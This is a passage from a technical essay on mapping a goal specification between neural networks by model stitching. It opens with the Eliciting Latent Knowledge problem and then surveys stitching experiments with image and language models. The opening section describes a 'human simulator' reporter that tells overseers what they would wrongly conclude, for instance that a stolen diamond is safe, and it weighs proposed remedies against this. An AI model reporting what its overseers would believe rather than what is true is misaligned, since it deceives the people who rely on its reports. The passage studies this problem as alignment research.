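Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and converts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. The two give the same answers on cases that people can check, so their loss on those cases is the same. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. When the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces them.

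Direct matching between networks has the same problem, because T's target is φ_A(x), which includes any mistakes that A makes about x. Suppose both networks receive footage from a tampered camera, and only B's features contain evidence of the tampering. A perfect T discards that evidence and returns A's mistaken features. The error in the bound at the start is then zero, but if the goal is to keep the diamond, the carried specification no longer captures that goal.

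Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a plausible case in which each would fail. One remedy is to improve the labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and then label what really happened. These labels would expose a reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulated a viewer thorough enough to check for every trick a person could invent. That reporter would still miss tampering that exploits physics nobody understands. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training one to explain it, so the explanations could lag behind the predictions.

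Other remedies penalize features that a simulator is likely to have. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because a simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary. However, the model of human reasoning has a fixed size and the dictionary may grow with the predictor, so for a large enough predictor the translator could be more complex. A penalty on computation time faces a similar objection, but Christiano and colleagues find it more promising because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, and the amount of work it avoids may grow with the predictor. The training cases may still be too easy for this reuse to matter.

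"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also suggests penalizing reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation, since the predicted video comes last. In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Partway through the calculation, it is already certain that people will see nothing wrong, but not yet certain whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops there to avoid the penalty would answer that the diamond is safe.

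ARC later invited outside proposals and received 197. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that would require small changes in the predictor's state to produce only small changes in the answer, effectively limiting the Lipschitz constant of the whole reporter. In a series of thefts where a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, a simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen goes up between two frames, while a translator's answer stays the same. ARC objected that the predictor's own representation might not be continuous. If it stored facts as sentences, inserting "not" would be a small change with a large effect, and even a translator's answers would have to jump.

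These replies show only that the remedies can fail, not that they usually will. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at about 50%. They also say that it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. An affine T can't carry out much human reasoning by itself, so it can imitate the checker only if B already represents, more or less linearly, what the checker would conclude. Language models might well do this, since they learn to predict what people write. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* studied the problem experimentally, using probes to find patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its output is false.

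### When low loss is informative

Low loss is good evidence that a map preserves a goal when the goal depends on features that vary a great deal and that the task also uses, as many goals do. Suppose a map leaves a share r of the total variance in A's features unexplained, and a share s of the total variance lies along u, the direction that a linear specification reads. The error along u cannot exceed the total error, so the unexplained share of u's variance is at most r/s. If r is 1%, a specification that reads a direction with 99% of the variance loses at most about 1%. For a direction with 10% of the variance the limit is 10%, and for one with 1% it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The map that lost b completely therefore still works very well for any goal about a.

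Task accuracy gives a similar guarantee. If A and the stitched model are each 95% accurate, they disagree on at most 10% of inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. A specification that depends only on A's predicted class therefore keeps its value on at least 90% of inputs.

A demanding task also leaves fewer directions unused. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text probably depends on many more features than sorting pictures into ten classes, so a low penalty on a language model should cover more of the goals people might have. In a related defence of stitching, Bansal and colleagues accept that its results depend on the task, but found that networks learn similar representations for a variety of natural tasks.

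In an example from de Blanc, one map suits some goals better than others. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc chooses the map that makes the old and new models' predictions about movements and observations agree as closely as possible, without reference to the goal. The agent can see when it is at either end, and the map matches the ends almost perfectly, so the goal carries over intact. The three middle positions look the same to the agent, and the map splits the central one about equally between the old second and third positions. If the goal had been to stand in the old third position, the carried goal would have given full value to the new fourth position and about half to the central one.

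## Stitching experiments that measure task accuracy

Most tests of maps between trained networks have measured how accurately the stitched model performs a task. Stitched image models usually do almost as well as the intact receiver and sometimes better, so a simple map is often enough to let one network use another's features. Accuracy is a much poorer guide to whether the mapped features match the receiver's own, or whether the two networks would make the same prediction for a particular input.

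### The first stitched networks

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether separately trained image classifiers contain different information or only arrange the same information differently. Their receiver was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones and classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of activation vectors, one for each region of the image, whose entries are called channels. The stitching layer was a bank of linear filters trained on the task loss.

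The lower layers came from three networks, one trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one on Places (a collection of pictures of scenes), and one on a mixture of the two. AlexNet alone got 43% of the test images wrong, and replacing its first layer with that of any of the three networks left the error at 43%. Replacing the first four layers raised the error to 46% with the ImageNet network, 49% with the mixed network and 54% with the Places network. Replacing the first five raised it to 50%, 52% and 65%, respectively. Without a trained stitching layer, the error was over 99%, about the same as guessing.

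Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that early layers compute general-purpose image features and later ones become specific to the training task. This matters for carrying a specification, because goals usually concern things like objects and people, which networks tend to represent in later layers.

The same paper also has an early example of a carried detector, although the map connects two views of a picture instead of two networks. Lenc and Vedaldi trained a linear classifier to distinguish dogs' heads from cats' heads using hand-designed features. They then rotated or rescaled the test pictures and used a fitted affine map to predict the features of the original pictures. The classifier did almost as well as before at every angle and scale with the map, but soon failed without it as the rotation or rescaling increased.

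### Regression and task-loss training compared

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a linear stitching layer. They used three convolutional designs, and in each experiment the source and receiver had the same design but different starting weights. Direct matching used least-squares regression, while task-loss matching trained the layer to make the stitched model reproduce the receiver's outputs. Training on the true labels instead gave much the same results.

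Task-loss matching recovered nearly all of the receiver's accuracy in most cases, and at worst 80% of it, after the first layer of a ResNet-20. Regression did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others, even though it gives the smallest squared error of any linear map on the data used to fit it. When Csiszárik and colleagues started task-loss training from the regression solution, the stitched model's outputs moved closer to the receiver's, while its features moved further from the receiver's.

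Part of the explanation is that a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much it matters for the task. Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the map to 4, 8 or 16 independent directions, so the result depended on which directions each method kept. Regression keeps the directions that explain the most variance in the receiver's features. Task-loss training did better with the same number of directions, so some of the directions that mattered for the task must have had little variance. A specification could also depend on low-variance directions.

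Maps that produce quite different outputs can also reach high accuracy. In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that copied its input exactly. They then trained the map to lower the CKA between its output and the original features while keeping the task loss low. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, ordinary stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of about 0.92.

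Training from different random starts can also produce maps that are about equally accurate but not interchangeable. At most layers of a small ten-layer network, a weighted average of two successful maps worked about as well as either one, but at the first three layers it often failed. Such an average is at least as close to the receiver's own features as the worse of the two maps, so when it failed, probably at least one of the maps sent inputs to points well away from those features. Checking a specification carried through these maps might give different results depending on the random start.

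### Networks with different seeds, training methods and resources

Bansal and colleagues worked at about the same time and used stitching to ask whether all good networks learn similar features. They freeze both networks and insert a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channel vector at every position in the picture by the same matrix. It can mix channels but can't move information from one part of the picture to another. Before and after it they place batch normalization, which rescales each channel to make training easier and leaves the whole layer affine once training ends. They fit this layer on the task's training set and measure the stitching penalty on the test set. (Their text calls a source "at least as good" as the receiver's own layers if the penalty is "non-negative". By their definition it should be zero or below, so this appears to be a slip.)

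To check that the stitching layer wasn't learning the task by itself, Bansal and colleagues also used a source network with random weights. The penalty was high at later layers but low at the first few. Because random features do nearly as well as trained ones at early layers, a low penalty there is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

Bansal and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random seeds stitched well at every layer. They tested pairs of networks from each of six designs on CIFAR-10, including a vision transformer and a 164-layer ResNet, and stitching reduced accuracy by at most about three percentage points. They call this property stitching connectivity, and conjecture that almost all networks produced by the same ordinary training procedure have it. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results.

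Bansal and colleagues then varied the training method. A supervised network learns from labelled images, whereas a self-supervised one learns features without labels, for instance by giving two altered copies of a picture similar representations. They added a simple classifier to each self-supervised network and stitched its lower layers into a supervised receiver. On ImageNet the penalty was at most about 5 points. On CIFAR-10, with a self-supervised method called SimCLR, it was at most 3 points, although CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

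Bansal and colleagues interpret this contrast as evidence that the representations differ only superficially, in directions that classification does not require. An affine map that stretches some directions and shrinks others can lower CKA without losing information, so low CKA doesn't prove that any is missing. Some information may still be missing, though, because losing features that the receiver doesn't use would not increase the 3-point penalty.

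In a related test, the source network had been trained only to separate animals from objects, and the receiver had been trained to distinguish all ten classes. The first half of the source's layers worked as well in the receiver as the receiver's own. Later layers were more sensitive to the source's training task, as Lenc and Vedaldi had also found.

Stitching can improve the receiver. Bansal and colleagues trained a receiver on 10,000 images and replaced its lower layers with those of a network trained on 25,000, which lowered its error. Sources that had trained for longer or had more channels per layer also improved weaker receivers, but narrow sources worked less well with wide receivers. CKA can't show which of two networks has better features, because it has the same value in both directions. Between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, it fell as low as 0.

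A negative penalty means that the stitched network classifies more accurately than the receiver. It also proves that T has not reproduced the receiver's features, since an exact map would have a penalty of zero. The transferred specification might still be right more often than the original if the better source network also represents the goal more accurately, but we can't determine that from a classification score.

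### Small errors that grow in later layers

The networks in these experiments were fairly small and had usually trained on similar data. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested large vision models that differ in both data and training method. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million images without any text, whereas SigLIP2 learned largely by matching images to text. Both had 24 layers in the versions tested. The main test used satellite images in 62 categories of land use, such as airfields and ports, with 14,260 images for training and 1,612 for testing.

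Direct matching, which Mai and colleagues call layer feature matching, left a distance on the order of only 0.001 between the mapped features and the receiver's own. The distance was much larger at the receiver's last layer, especially when the stitch was near the input. The receiver's frozen layers can amplify an error. If every layer increased the error by 30%, for example, an error of 0.001 after layer 2 would reach about 0.32 after the remaining 22 layers, while the same error after layer 22 would reach only about 0.0017.

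Mai and colleagues therefore fitted the map by comparing features at the end of the receiver:

minimise over T the average of ‖A_up(T(φ_B(x))) − A_up(φ_A(x))‖²,

where A_up stops at the receiver's final features, before any classifier. They call this final-feature matching, and it needs no labels. If T makes a small error e at the stitch, the error at the end is roughly Je, where J is the matrix of derivatives of A_up. Layer matching minimises the size of e, whereas final-feature matching approximately minimises the size of Je, so it puts most weight on the errors that later layers would amplify.

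This is the distance that matters for a specification defined on A's final features. The method is less reliable for a specification defined at the stitch, because it doesn't penalize errors that the later layers remove. However, Mai and colleagues found that final-feature matching kept the distance at the stitch about as low as layer matching did.

With DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP2 as the receiver, stitched after layer 2, task-loss training gave 25.1% accuracy. Layer matching gave 49.4% and final-feature matching 51.4%, both with a linear classifier trained on the stitched model's final features. This 2-point gap between the matching methods is small for a test set of this size, but final-feature matching was more accurate at all six positions tested. Its lead was smallest at layer 2 and largest at layer 18, where it was 10.4 points. Errors that grow from layer to layer should do the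 most harm when many layers remain, so they can't fully explain final-feature matching's higher accuracy.

The matching methods found maps of the same kind that worked much better, so the poor result of task-loss training doesn't mean that the two models are incompatible. Mai and colleagues blame the training signal, which must pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitching layer. Overfitting to the small training set may also have contributed. Task-loss training reached 51.7% accuracy when it started from the map found by final-feature matching, but only 33.1% when it started from the one found by layer matching. A high measured penalty can therefore mean that training failed to find a good map, even if one exists.

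The stitching layer in these comparisons was a two-layer nonlinear network, which is more flexible than the affine layers of earlier experiments. A linear probe applied after such a map is no longer a linear probe on B, and the map may perform part of the task itself. Mai and colleagues also tried a linear layer, trained first to match final features and then on the task loss. At layer 2 it reached only 26.1% from DINOv2 to SigLIP2, but 50.3% in the other direction. From layer 10 onwards it was within four points of the nonlinear layer in both directions, so stitching the large models doesn't generally require a nonlinear map.

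### How much the stitching layer adds

DINOv2 with a linear classifier and no stitching layer scored 46.7% on the satellite images, and SigLIP2 scored 53.5%. Many stitched models scored around 70%, but their stitching layers had trained on the satellite task and the original models had not. To separate the two effects, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of layer into a single model and trained it in the same way. This is the self-stitch control. Accuracies on the satellite images, in per cent, were as follows:

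| Source → receiver | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

At layer 22, the extra layer alone raised DINOv2's accuracy from 46.7% to 69.9%. Taking the lower layers from SigLIP2 added another 2.3 points. Without the extra-layer control, the 25.5-point gain would have looked like a benefit of combining two models.

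The remaining gain is small but fairly consistent. Mai and colleagues report 22 results for stitches between DINOv2 and SigLIP2, covering the satellite images, two other classification datasets and a task that involves labelling every pixel of a scene. The stitched model beat both self-stitched models in 20 of these results and was slightly behind the better one in the other two. Mai and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 and SigLIP2 have complementary strengths.

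The source has to contain the information the task needs. CLIP, an older model trained on images and captions, was a weaker source than SigLIP2. Stitching it into SigLIP2 at layer 22 gave 62.9% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for SigLIP2 stitched to itself. Stitching SigLIP2 into CLIP gave 71.9%. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak source discards information that even a strong receiver can't recover. That loss would be just as serious for a carried specification.

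Mai and colleagues also fitted stitching layers on 1.1 million general images, using final-feature matching, and then trained only a linear classifier for each task. Accuracy on the satellite images was within one point of what they got with layers fitted to those images, and on pictures of moths and butterflies it was the same or better. This is encouraging for carrying specifications, since a map fitted on general images is less likely to have kept only what one task needs.

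### Similar accuracy, different answers

Mai and colleagues compared SigLIP2 stitched into DINOv2 at layer 22 with self-stitched DINOv2 on the same 1,612 satellite images. The first model was right on 163 images that self-stitched DINOv2 got wrong, and wrong on 126 that self-stitched DINOv2 got right. Its accuracy was only 2.3 points higher, but the two models gave different answers on at least 289 images (18%). The value of a specification that depended on the predicted category could differ between the models on all of these images.

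On 313 images, one self-stitched model was right and the other was wrong. The stitched model agreed with SigLIP2, its source, on 202 of these and with DINOv2 on 111. In the moth and butterfly test, where DINOv2 was clearly stronger, stitched models tended to agree with DINOv2 whether it was the source or the receiver. If carried specifications behave the same way, their verdicts will sometimes reflect how B represents an input instead of how A does. That could be an improvement if B is right, but the specification's author would not have checked those verdicts on A.

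These counts still cover only the categories in the test. Task accuracy shows that the receiver can use the mapped features for that task, but it can still be misleading about what the features represent, as the controlled experiments in the next section demonstrate.

### Stitched language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image models. Bansal and colleagues suggested language as a next step because language tasks are more varied, but researchers have stitched language models mainly to save computation. According to *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), ESTA (2024) joined blocks of pretrained language models, and StitchLLM (2025) used the same approach to run models with limited resources. In both systems, simple rules based on the number of layers determined where the models were joined.

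Sanyal and colleagues replace these rules with KLAS, which puts a small linear classifier after each block of both networks and joins blocks whose classifiers make similar predictions, as measured by KL divergence. In a test on a family of image transformers, KLAS recovered 89% of the joins in a set known to work well, compared with 33% for direct-matching error and 5.5% for CKA. A high CKA was therefore of little use for choosing where to stitch. Sanyal and colleagues also applied KLAS to language models, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

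Mai and colleagues used stitching to save computation in a language model that takes images as input. Such models sometimes use two vision models, which doubles the computation needed to process each image. When CLIP and DINOv2 shared their first 22 layers, the combination gave 45% of the average benefit of a full second vision model for 4.3% extra computation. Sharing 14 layers gave 84% of the benefit for 39% extra computation.

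Scores like these work for choosing an efficient model, but they cover few of the features that a specification might use. Loss on a wide range of ordinary text would be a more demanding test of a stitched language model.

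## Controlled experiments in which the networks are known to differ

Stitching accuracy can measure similarity only if it drops when the representations differ. To test this, researchers have stitched representations known to differ, such as those from an early layer and a late one, or from a network that recognizes colours and one that recognizes shapes. With task-loss matching, the accuracy often stays high anyway.

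### Late layers stitched into early ones

Bansal and colleagues stitched only layers at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also stitched layers at different depths. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, they used task-loss matching to stitch every block of the source into every block of the receiver.

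Most layers stitched well into nearly every earlier layer of the receiver, although the researchers had expected each to fit only one or two layers at about the same depth. Accuracy was high (near 90%) whenever j/J ≤ i/I, where i is the layer taken from a source with I layers and j is the layer it replaces in a receiver with J layers. The output of a late block could therefore replace the output of the receiver's first block, and the receiver would process it again with little loss of accuracy. Untrained networks stitched poorly unless the untrained part was only a few layers long, so the stitching layer wasn't learning the whole task by itself.

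One possible explanation is that a classifier discards detail from layer to layer until little but the class remains. The stitching layer then only has to pass on the class, which fits Almudévar and Ortega's result that perfect stitching depends only on information about the correct answer. Hernandez and colleagues also suggest a "hacking hypothesis", in which the stitching layer produces vectors unlike any the receiver normally computes, but which still lead it to the right answer. Both explanations could be true, and both are a problem for a specification. A specification defined at an early layer may depend on detail about a picture that a late layer of the source no longer has.

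To test the hacking hypothesis, Hernandez and colleagues measured how far the mapped vectors were from the receiver's own, using a directly matched map as the baseline. They predicted that the task-loss map would be worse by many orders of magnitude. It was usually worse, but by a smaller and less consistent margin than predicted, so they left the question open.

### Is a layer most similar to itself?

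Balogh and Jelasity gave stitching a very easy test, in which each layer of a network should be found most similar to itself. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, then stitched every block of each network into every block of the same network. A method passes for a given block if it gives that block the highest similarity score. They also ran a harder test between networks with different seeds, where the block at the same depth should score highest. The table gives the percentage of cases passed.

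| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task-loss matching passed the easy test for 51 of 80 ResNet blocks and 29 of 120 transformer blocks. Some blocks may have failed by tiny margins, since many stitches reach almost the same accuracy. But Balogh and Jelasity started task-loss training from the directly matched map, which is the identity for a block stitched to itself, so training began at the exact answer and moved away from it.

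They then looked at where the mapped vectors ended up. For each layer of the receiver, they trained a separate classifier on the receiver's genuine activation vectors at that layer. If the classifier gives a vector h the score z_k(h) for class k, the energy of h is

E(h) = −log Σ exp(z_k(h)),

where the sum runs over the classes. Energy is low when at least one class gets a high score. Balogh and Jelasity trained the classifier further to push the energy below −25 for genuine vectors and above −7 for vectors that the receiver computes from a large collection of unrelated images. The result is an out-of-distribution detector, in which high energy indicates that a vector is unlike those the receiver normally produces.

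To score a map, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen mapped vector has higher energy than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two kinds of vector completely. For task-loss matching, the value was close to 1 for most pairs of layers, even though accuracy was usually excellent. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers stitched to themselves also ended up out of distribution, even though the map started as the identity. These results are much better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than the distances Hernandez and colleagues measured.

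With direct matching, by contrast, accuracy was low whenever the mapped vectors were out of distribution. Checking accuracy therefore tends to expose a bad directly matched map.

People usually train and test a probe on a network's own vectors. If T maps B's vectors outside the region that A's own vectors occupy, we can't use the probe's accuracy on A to estimate its accuracy on B. The probe may still be right about B, because the mapped vectors may be unusual only in directions that it ignores, but we couldn't tell this from the stitching score.

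Balogh and Jelasity also removed known amounts of information from a layer by restricting its vectors to progressively fewer independent directions. A good similarity index should fall as the accuracy of a linear probe on the remaining information falls. Across three datasets and two network designs, the rank correlation with probe accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching scored by accuracy, and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

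They still consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not similar, presumably because a map can lower the task loss without matching the representations, so if it still fails, the first layer contains little usable information. This may overrate the method, because training on task loss can also fail to find a good map when one exists, as it did for Mai and colleagues.

### Colour networks stitched into shape networks

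None of the experiments described so far controlled what the networks learned. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) did so in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using coloured versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained two networks on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds. The pictures were labelled by digit for the shape network and by background colour for the colour network, so the other feature was useless for predicting the label. They trained a third network, the patch network, only on plain patches of colour. All three were ResNet-18s, and the stitching layer was the same kind that Bansal and colleagues had used.

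For the stitching, Smith and colleagues used matched pictures, in which every 0 has a red background, every 1 a green one, and so on, so that both shape and colour give the right answer. The shape network alone classified 97.8% of these pictures correctly. When the layers before its first residual block came from the colour network or the patch network, the stitched model classified 99.9% correctly. Stitched models using layers from the colour network also scored higher than the shape network alone at the other four positions tested. By the usual criterion, a network that recognizes colours and a network that recognizes shapes have compatible representations.

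Suppose the specification is the shape network's detector for the digit 3. T can fit the matched pictures by mapping the background colour of the 3s to the features of a 3. The detector carried over by T would then work perfectly in testing but fire on a 7 with that background.

Training gave the colour network no reason to represent the digits, but no strong reason to discard them either, so T may have used shape information that remained. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits from the images. They stitched the patch network into a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colour patches, with one colour standing for each digit. The receiver's accuracy on real digits was 99.0%, and the stitched model's accuracy on the patches was 100% at every position. A red patch contains no digit shape, so T must have mapped red to a representation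 that the receiver classifies as a 0.

Next they used no source network. They picked ten random points in the receiver's activation space, one per class, and made thousands of noisy copies of each. After they trained a stitching layer on these "representations", the shape network classified them as accurately as it classified pictures.

Smith and colleagues tested whether the stitching layer was too flexible by penalising the size of its weights when stitching a colour network into a shape network. With a mild penalty, accuracy was still at least 99.9%. Larger penalties often made stitching fail, but they also lowered the accuracy of a network stitched to itself.

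### The same tests on larger networks

These are toy problems, so Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 networks. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each stitched model classified correctly, by the position of the stitching layer. The last column is the receiver's accuracy without stitching.

| Source → receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Before classifier | Receiver alone |
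|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The noise now had 1,000 clusters, one for each ImageNet class. From the third block on, the ImageNet network classified noise far better than it classifies photographs.

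The birdsong network had learned to identify ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Smith and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into it and used photographs from ten ImageNet classes, assigning each class to one species. The stitched model scored higher than the birdsong network only when the stitching layer came just before the final classifier.

That position is a very weak test. The rest of the receiver there is a single linear step, h ↦ Wh + c. With T(h) = Mh + b in front of it, the stitched model computes

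WMh + Wb + c.

If the rows of W are linearly independent, WM can be any matrix of that size, so the stitched model can be any linear classifier on the source's features, whatever the receiver learned. The 88.4% therefore measures how well a linear classifier can separate ten kinds of photograph using ImageNet features, and is not evidence about birdsong. The noise result before block 3 is much more impressive, because most of a frozen ImageNet network lies between the stitching layer and the output.

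The Stylized network comes from earlier work that found ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Its training pictures keep the shapes of objects but have misleading textures, which forces it to use shape. Stitching the ordinary network into it worked from block 3 on. The 60.2% is the Stylized network's score on ordinary photographs, which is higher than its score on its own pictures. Stitching the Stylized network into the ordinary one failed at every position, scoring at most 49.2% against a baseline of 76.1%. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the source network, since it gets only 56.2% on stylized pictures by itself. Their baseline was also stricter than the usual one, which is the receiver's score on the stitching task. The ordinary network gets only 7.2% on stylized pictures, so even this stitch would pass by the usual standard.

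In another experiment, the source and the receiver were the same network. Smith and colleagues cut a trained digit classifier in two, put a stitching layer between the halves, and trained that layer with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. When the cut was in the later layers, the stitched network was as accurate on the shifted labels as the original network was on the correct ones, although the greyscale digit network always lost some accuracy when the cut was in the early layers. The identity map matches the two halves exactly, but the trained map would make a detector for 8s fire on 7s.

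### Separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the source's vectors form well-separated clusters, one for each class. A stitching layer trained on labels has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver gives the right label. It can do this whether the clusters come from colour, birdsong or a random number generator.

If this is right, blurring the clusters should lower the accuracy, and it did. With noise of radius 0.5 around each centre, a digit network classified 99.7% of the noise vectors correctly, and with radius 1.0 it classified 96.0% correctly. Its own accuracy on digits was 98%, so adjusting the noise can make the stitching penalty positive, negative or zero. Fewer clusters were also easier to classify, and with only two, the ImageNet network reached 100% after one pass through the training data. The failure of the Stylized source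 also fits this explanation, since its classes are poorly separated.

The account also explains a contradiction in how Bansal and colleagues interpreted a negative penalty, which they took to mean that the source's features are better than the receiver's. Putting the patch network's lower layers into the shape network raised accuracy on the matched pictures from 97.8% to 99.9%, and putting the shape network's lower layers into the patch network raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each network's features would have to be better than the other's. Most of the shape network's gain comes from the stitching layer, since stitching the shape network to itself already raised accuracy to 99.5%.

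Smith and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the vectors occupied in the receiver's first layer after the stitch. At some positions, this number differed clearly between sources, even though all of them stitched successfully.

### Is this a fair test of stitching?

In several of these experiments, the stitching layer learns a task that the receiver was not trained on, such as classifying colour patches, noise or photographs of animals as birdsong. Nobody would shift the labels by one to compare two networks, either. One could reply that the results show only that an affine layer can rearrange a few well-separated clusters when trained to, and that ordinary stitching, on the receiver's own task, is still valid.

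Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these tests depart from the usual setting, and say they had to in order to rule out leaked information. The experiment with matched pictures stays within the usual setting, because its labels are the digits that the shape network learned to recognize, and the network had seen digits on all of those backgrounds. But that experiment can't rule out leaked shape information. So every experiment is open to the objection either that its task is unfair or that information may have leaked.

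I don't think this justifies keeping the usual interpretation of stitching accuracy. The cluster account explains both groups of results, while leakage explains only the results on the matched pictures. The situation in the matched pictures also comes up constantly for a carried specification, because data in which two properties go together is extremely common.

The better defence of stitching is that a control with an untrained source, like the one Bansal and colleagues used, would have exposed the problem. When Smith and colleagues ran this control with colour patches and the greyscale digit network, the untrained source also scored 100% at every position. On the matched pictures, untrained sources even beat the shape network's own score. Anyone who saw these results would have concluded that the task was too easy to test similarity. Smith and colleagues see them as more support for their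 argument, since colours stay separable even after untrained layers. Both readings seem right to me, because the control can show that a test is uninformative but can't show whether the two networks use the same information.

### Matching the receiver's later layers

One repair is to make the stitched model imitate the receiver's internal calculation as well as its answers. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call their version functional latent alignment (FuLA). Let a_l(x) be the receiver's own vector at layer l for the input x, and let â_l(x) be the vector at the same layer of the stitched model. If the stitching layer feeds into the receiver after layer j, and the receiver has k layers, FuLA minimises over T the average of

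Σ C_l · ‖â_l(x) − a_l(x)‖ / ‖a_l(x)‖,

where l runs from j to k − 1 and the weights C_l add up to 1. Dividing by the length of a_l(x) stops layers with large activations from dominating. By default all the weights are equal.

This is direct matching with rescaled errors if all the weight is on layer j, and close to the final-feature matching of Mai and colleagues if it is all on layer k − 1. FuLA is between the two and, like them, uses no labels. It penalizes an error at the stitch more if later layers amplify it, but T must still match some information that the final answer doesn't need.

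Athanasiadis and colleagues compared FuLA with direct matching and with two forms of task-loss matching, one trained on the true labels and the other on the receiver's output probabilities. They stitched four ResNet-18 sources into one receiver trained on CIFAR-10. The sources were the receiver itself, a network with another seed, a network trained with SimCLR, and a network trained on pictures containing a few coloured pixels that indicated the class. The last network relied on those pixels so heavily that it barely beat chance on ordinary pictures. For that source, they fitted and tested the stitching layer on pictures with the pixels.

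They scored each stitched model by how closely its class probabilities matched the receiver's on each image. If p and q are the two lists of probabilities, the score is p · q / max(p · p, q · q). It is 1 when the lists are identical and 0.61 when they are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5).

FuLA did not solve the problem. In the deep layers, all four methods gave high scores to the network that relied on the coloured pixels. Even the methods that match features did so because, by that depth, a classifier's vectors for different cats lie close together. A map that identifies a cat from the coloured pixels and returns the receiver's typical cat vector will therefore have a small error on every cat. In several designs, direct matching gave this network a lower score, but only until the last layers.

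### Fitting the map on inputs that the source confuses

The repair that did detect the difference changes the data instead of the loss. For each training picture x, Athanasiadis and colleagues construct another input x′ that the source represents in almost the same way:

‖φ_B(x′) − φ_B(x)‖ / ‖φ_B(x)‖ ≤ ρ,

for some small ρ. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels for 200 steps to bring the two vectors together. The result need not resemble x to a person, or to network A.

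They then fit T on the constructed inputs and test it on ordinary ones. With direct matching, fitting minimises the average of

‖T(φ_B(x′)) − φ_A(x′)‖.

Since φ_B(x′) is almost equal to φ_B(x), T receives practically the same vectors as in ordinary stitching, and only its targets can differ. If A also represents x′ like x, the targets are the usual ones and T works on ordinary pictures. If A represents x′ quite differently, T learns to produce the wrong vectors and fails the test. For example, suppose B is a colour network and A is a shape network, and that x is a 0 on a red background and x′ is a red picture with no recognisable shape. A would not represent x′ as a 0, so T would not learn to map red to A's representation of a 0.

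Athanasiadis and colleagues call this invariance-aware stitching because it checks whether changes that leave B's vectors the same also leave A's the same. The targets must come from the receiver. If the true labels are the targets, x′ keeps the label of x, so replacing x with x′ changes almost nothing. In their experiments, results with true labels were much the same on both kinds of input, which also gives some reassurance that the constructed inputs were good enough.

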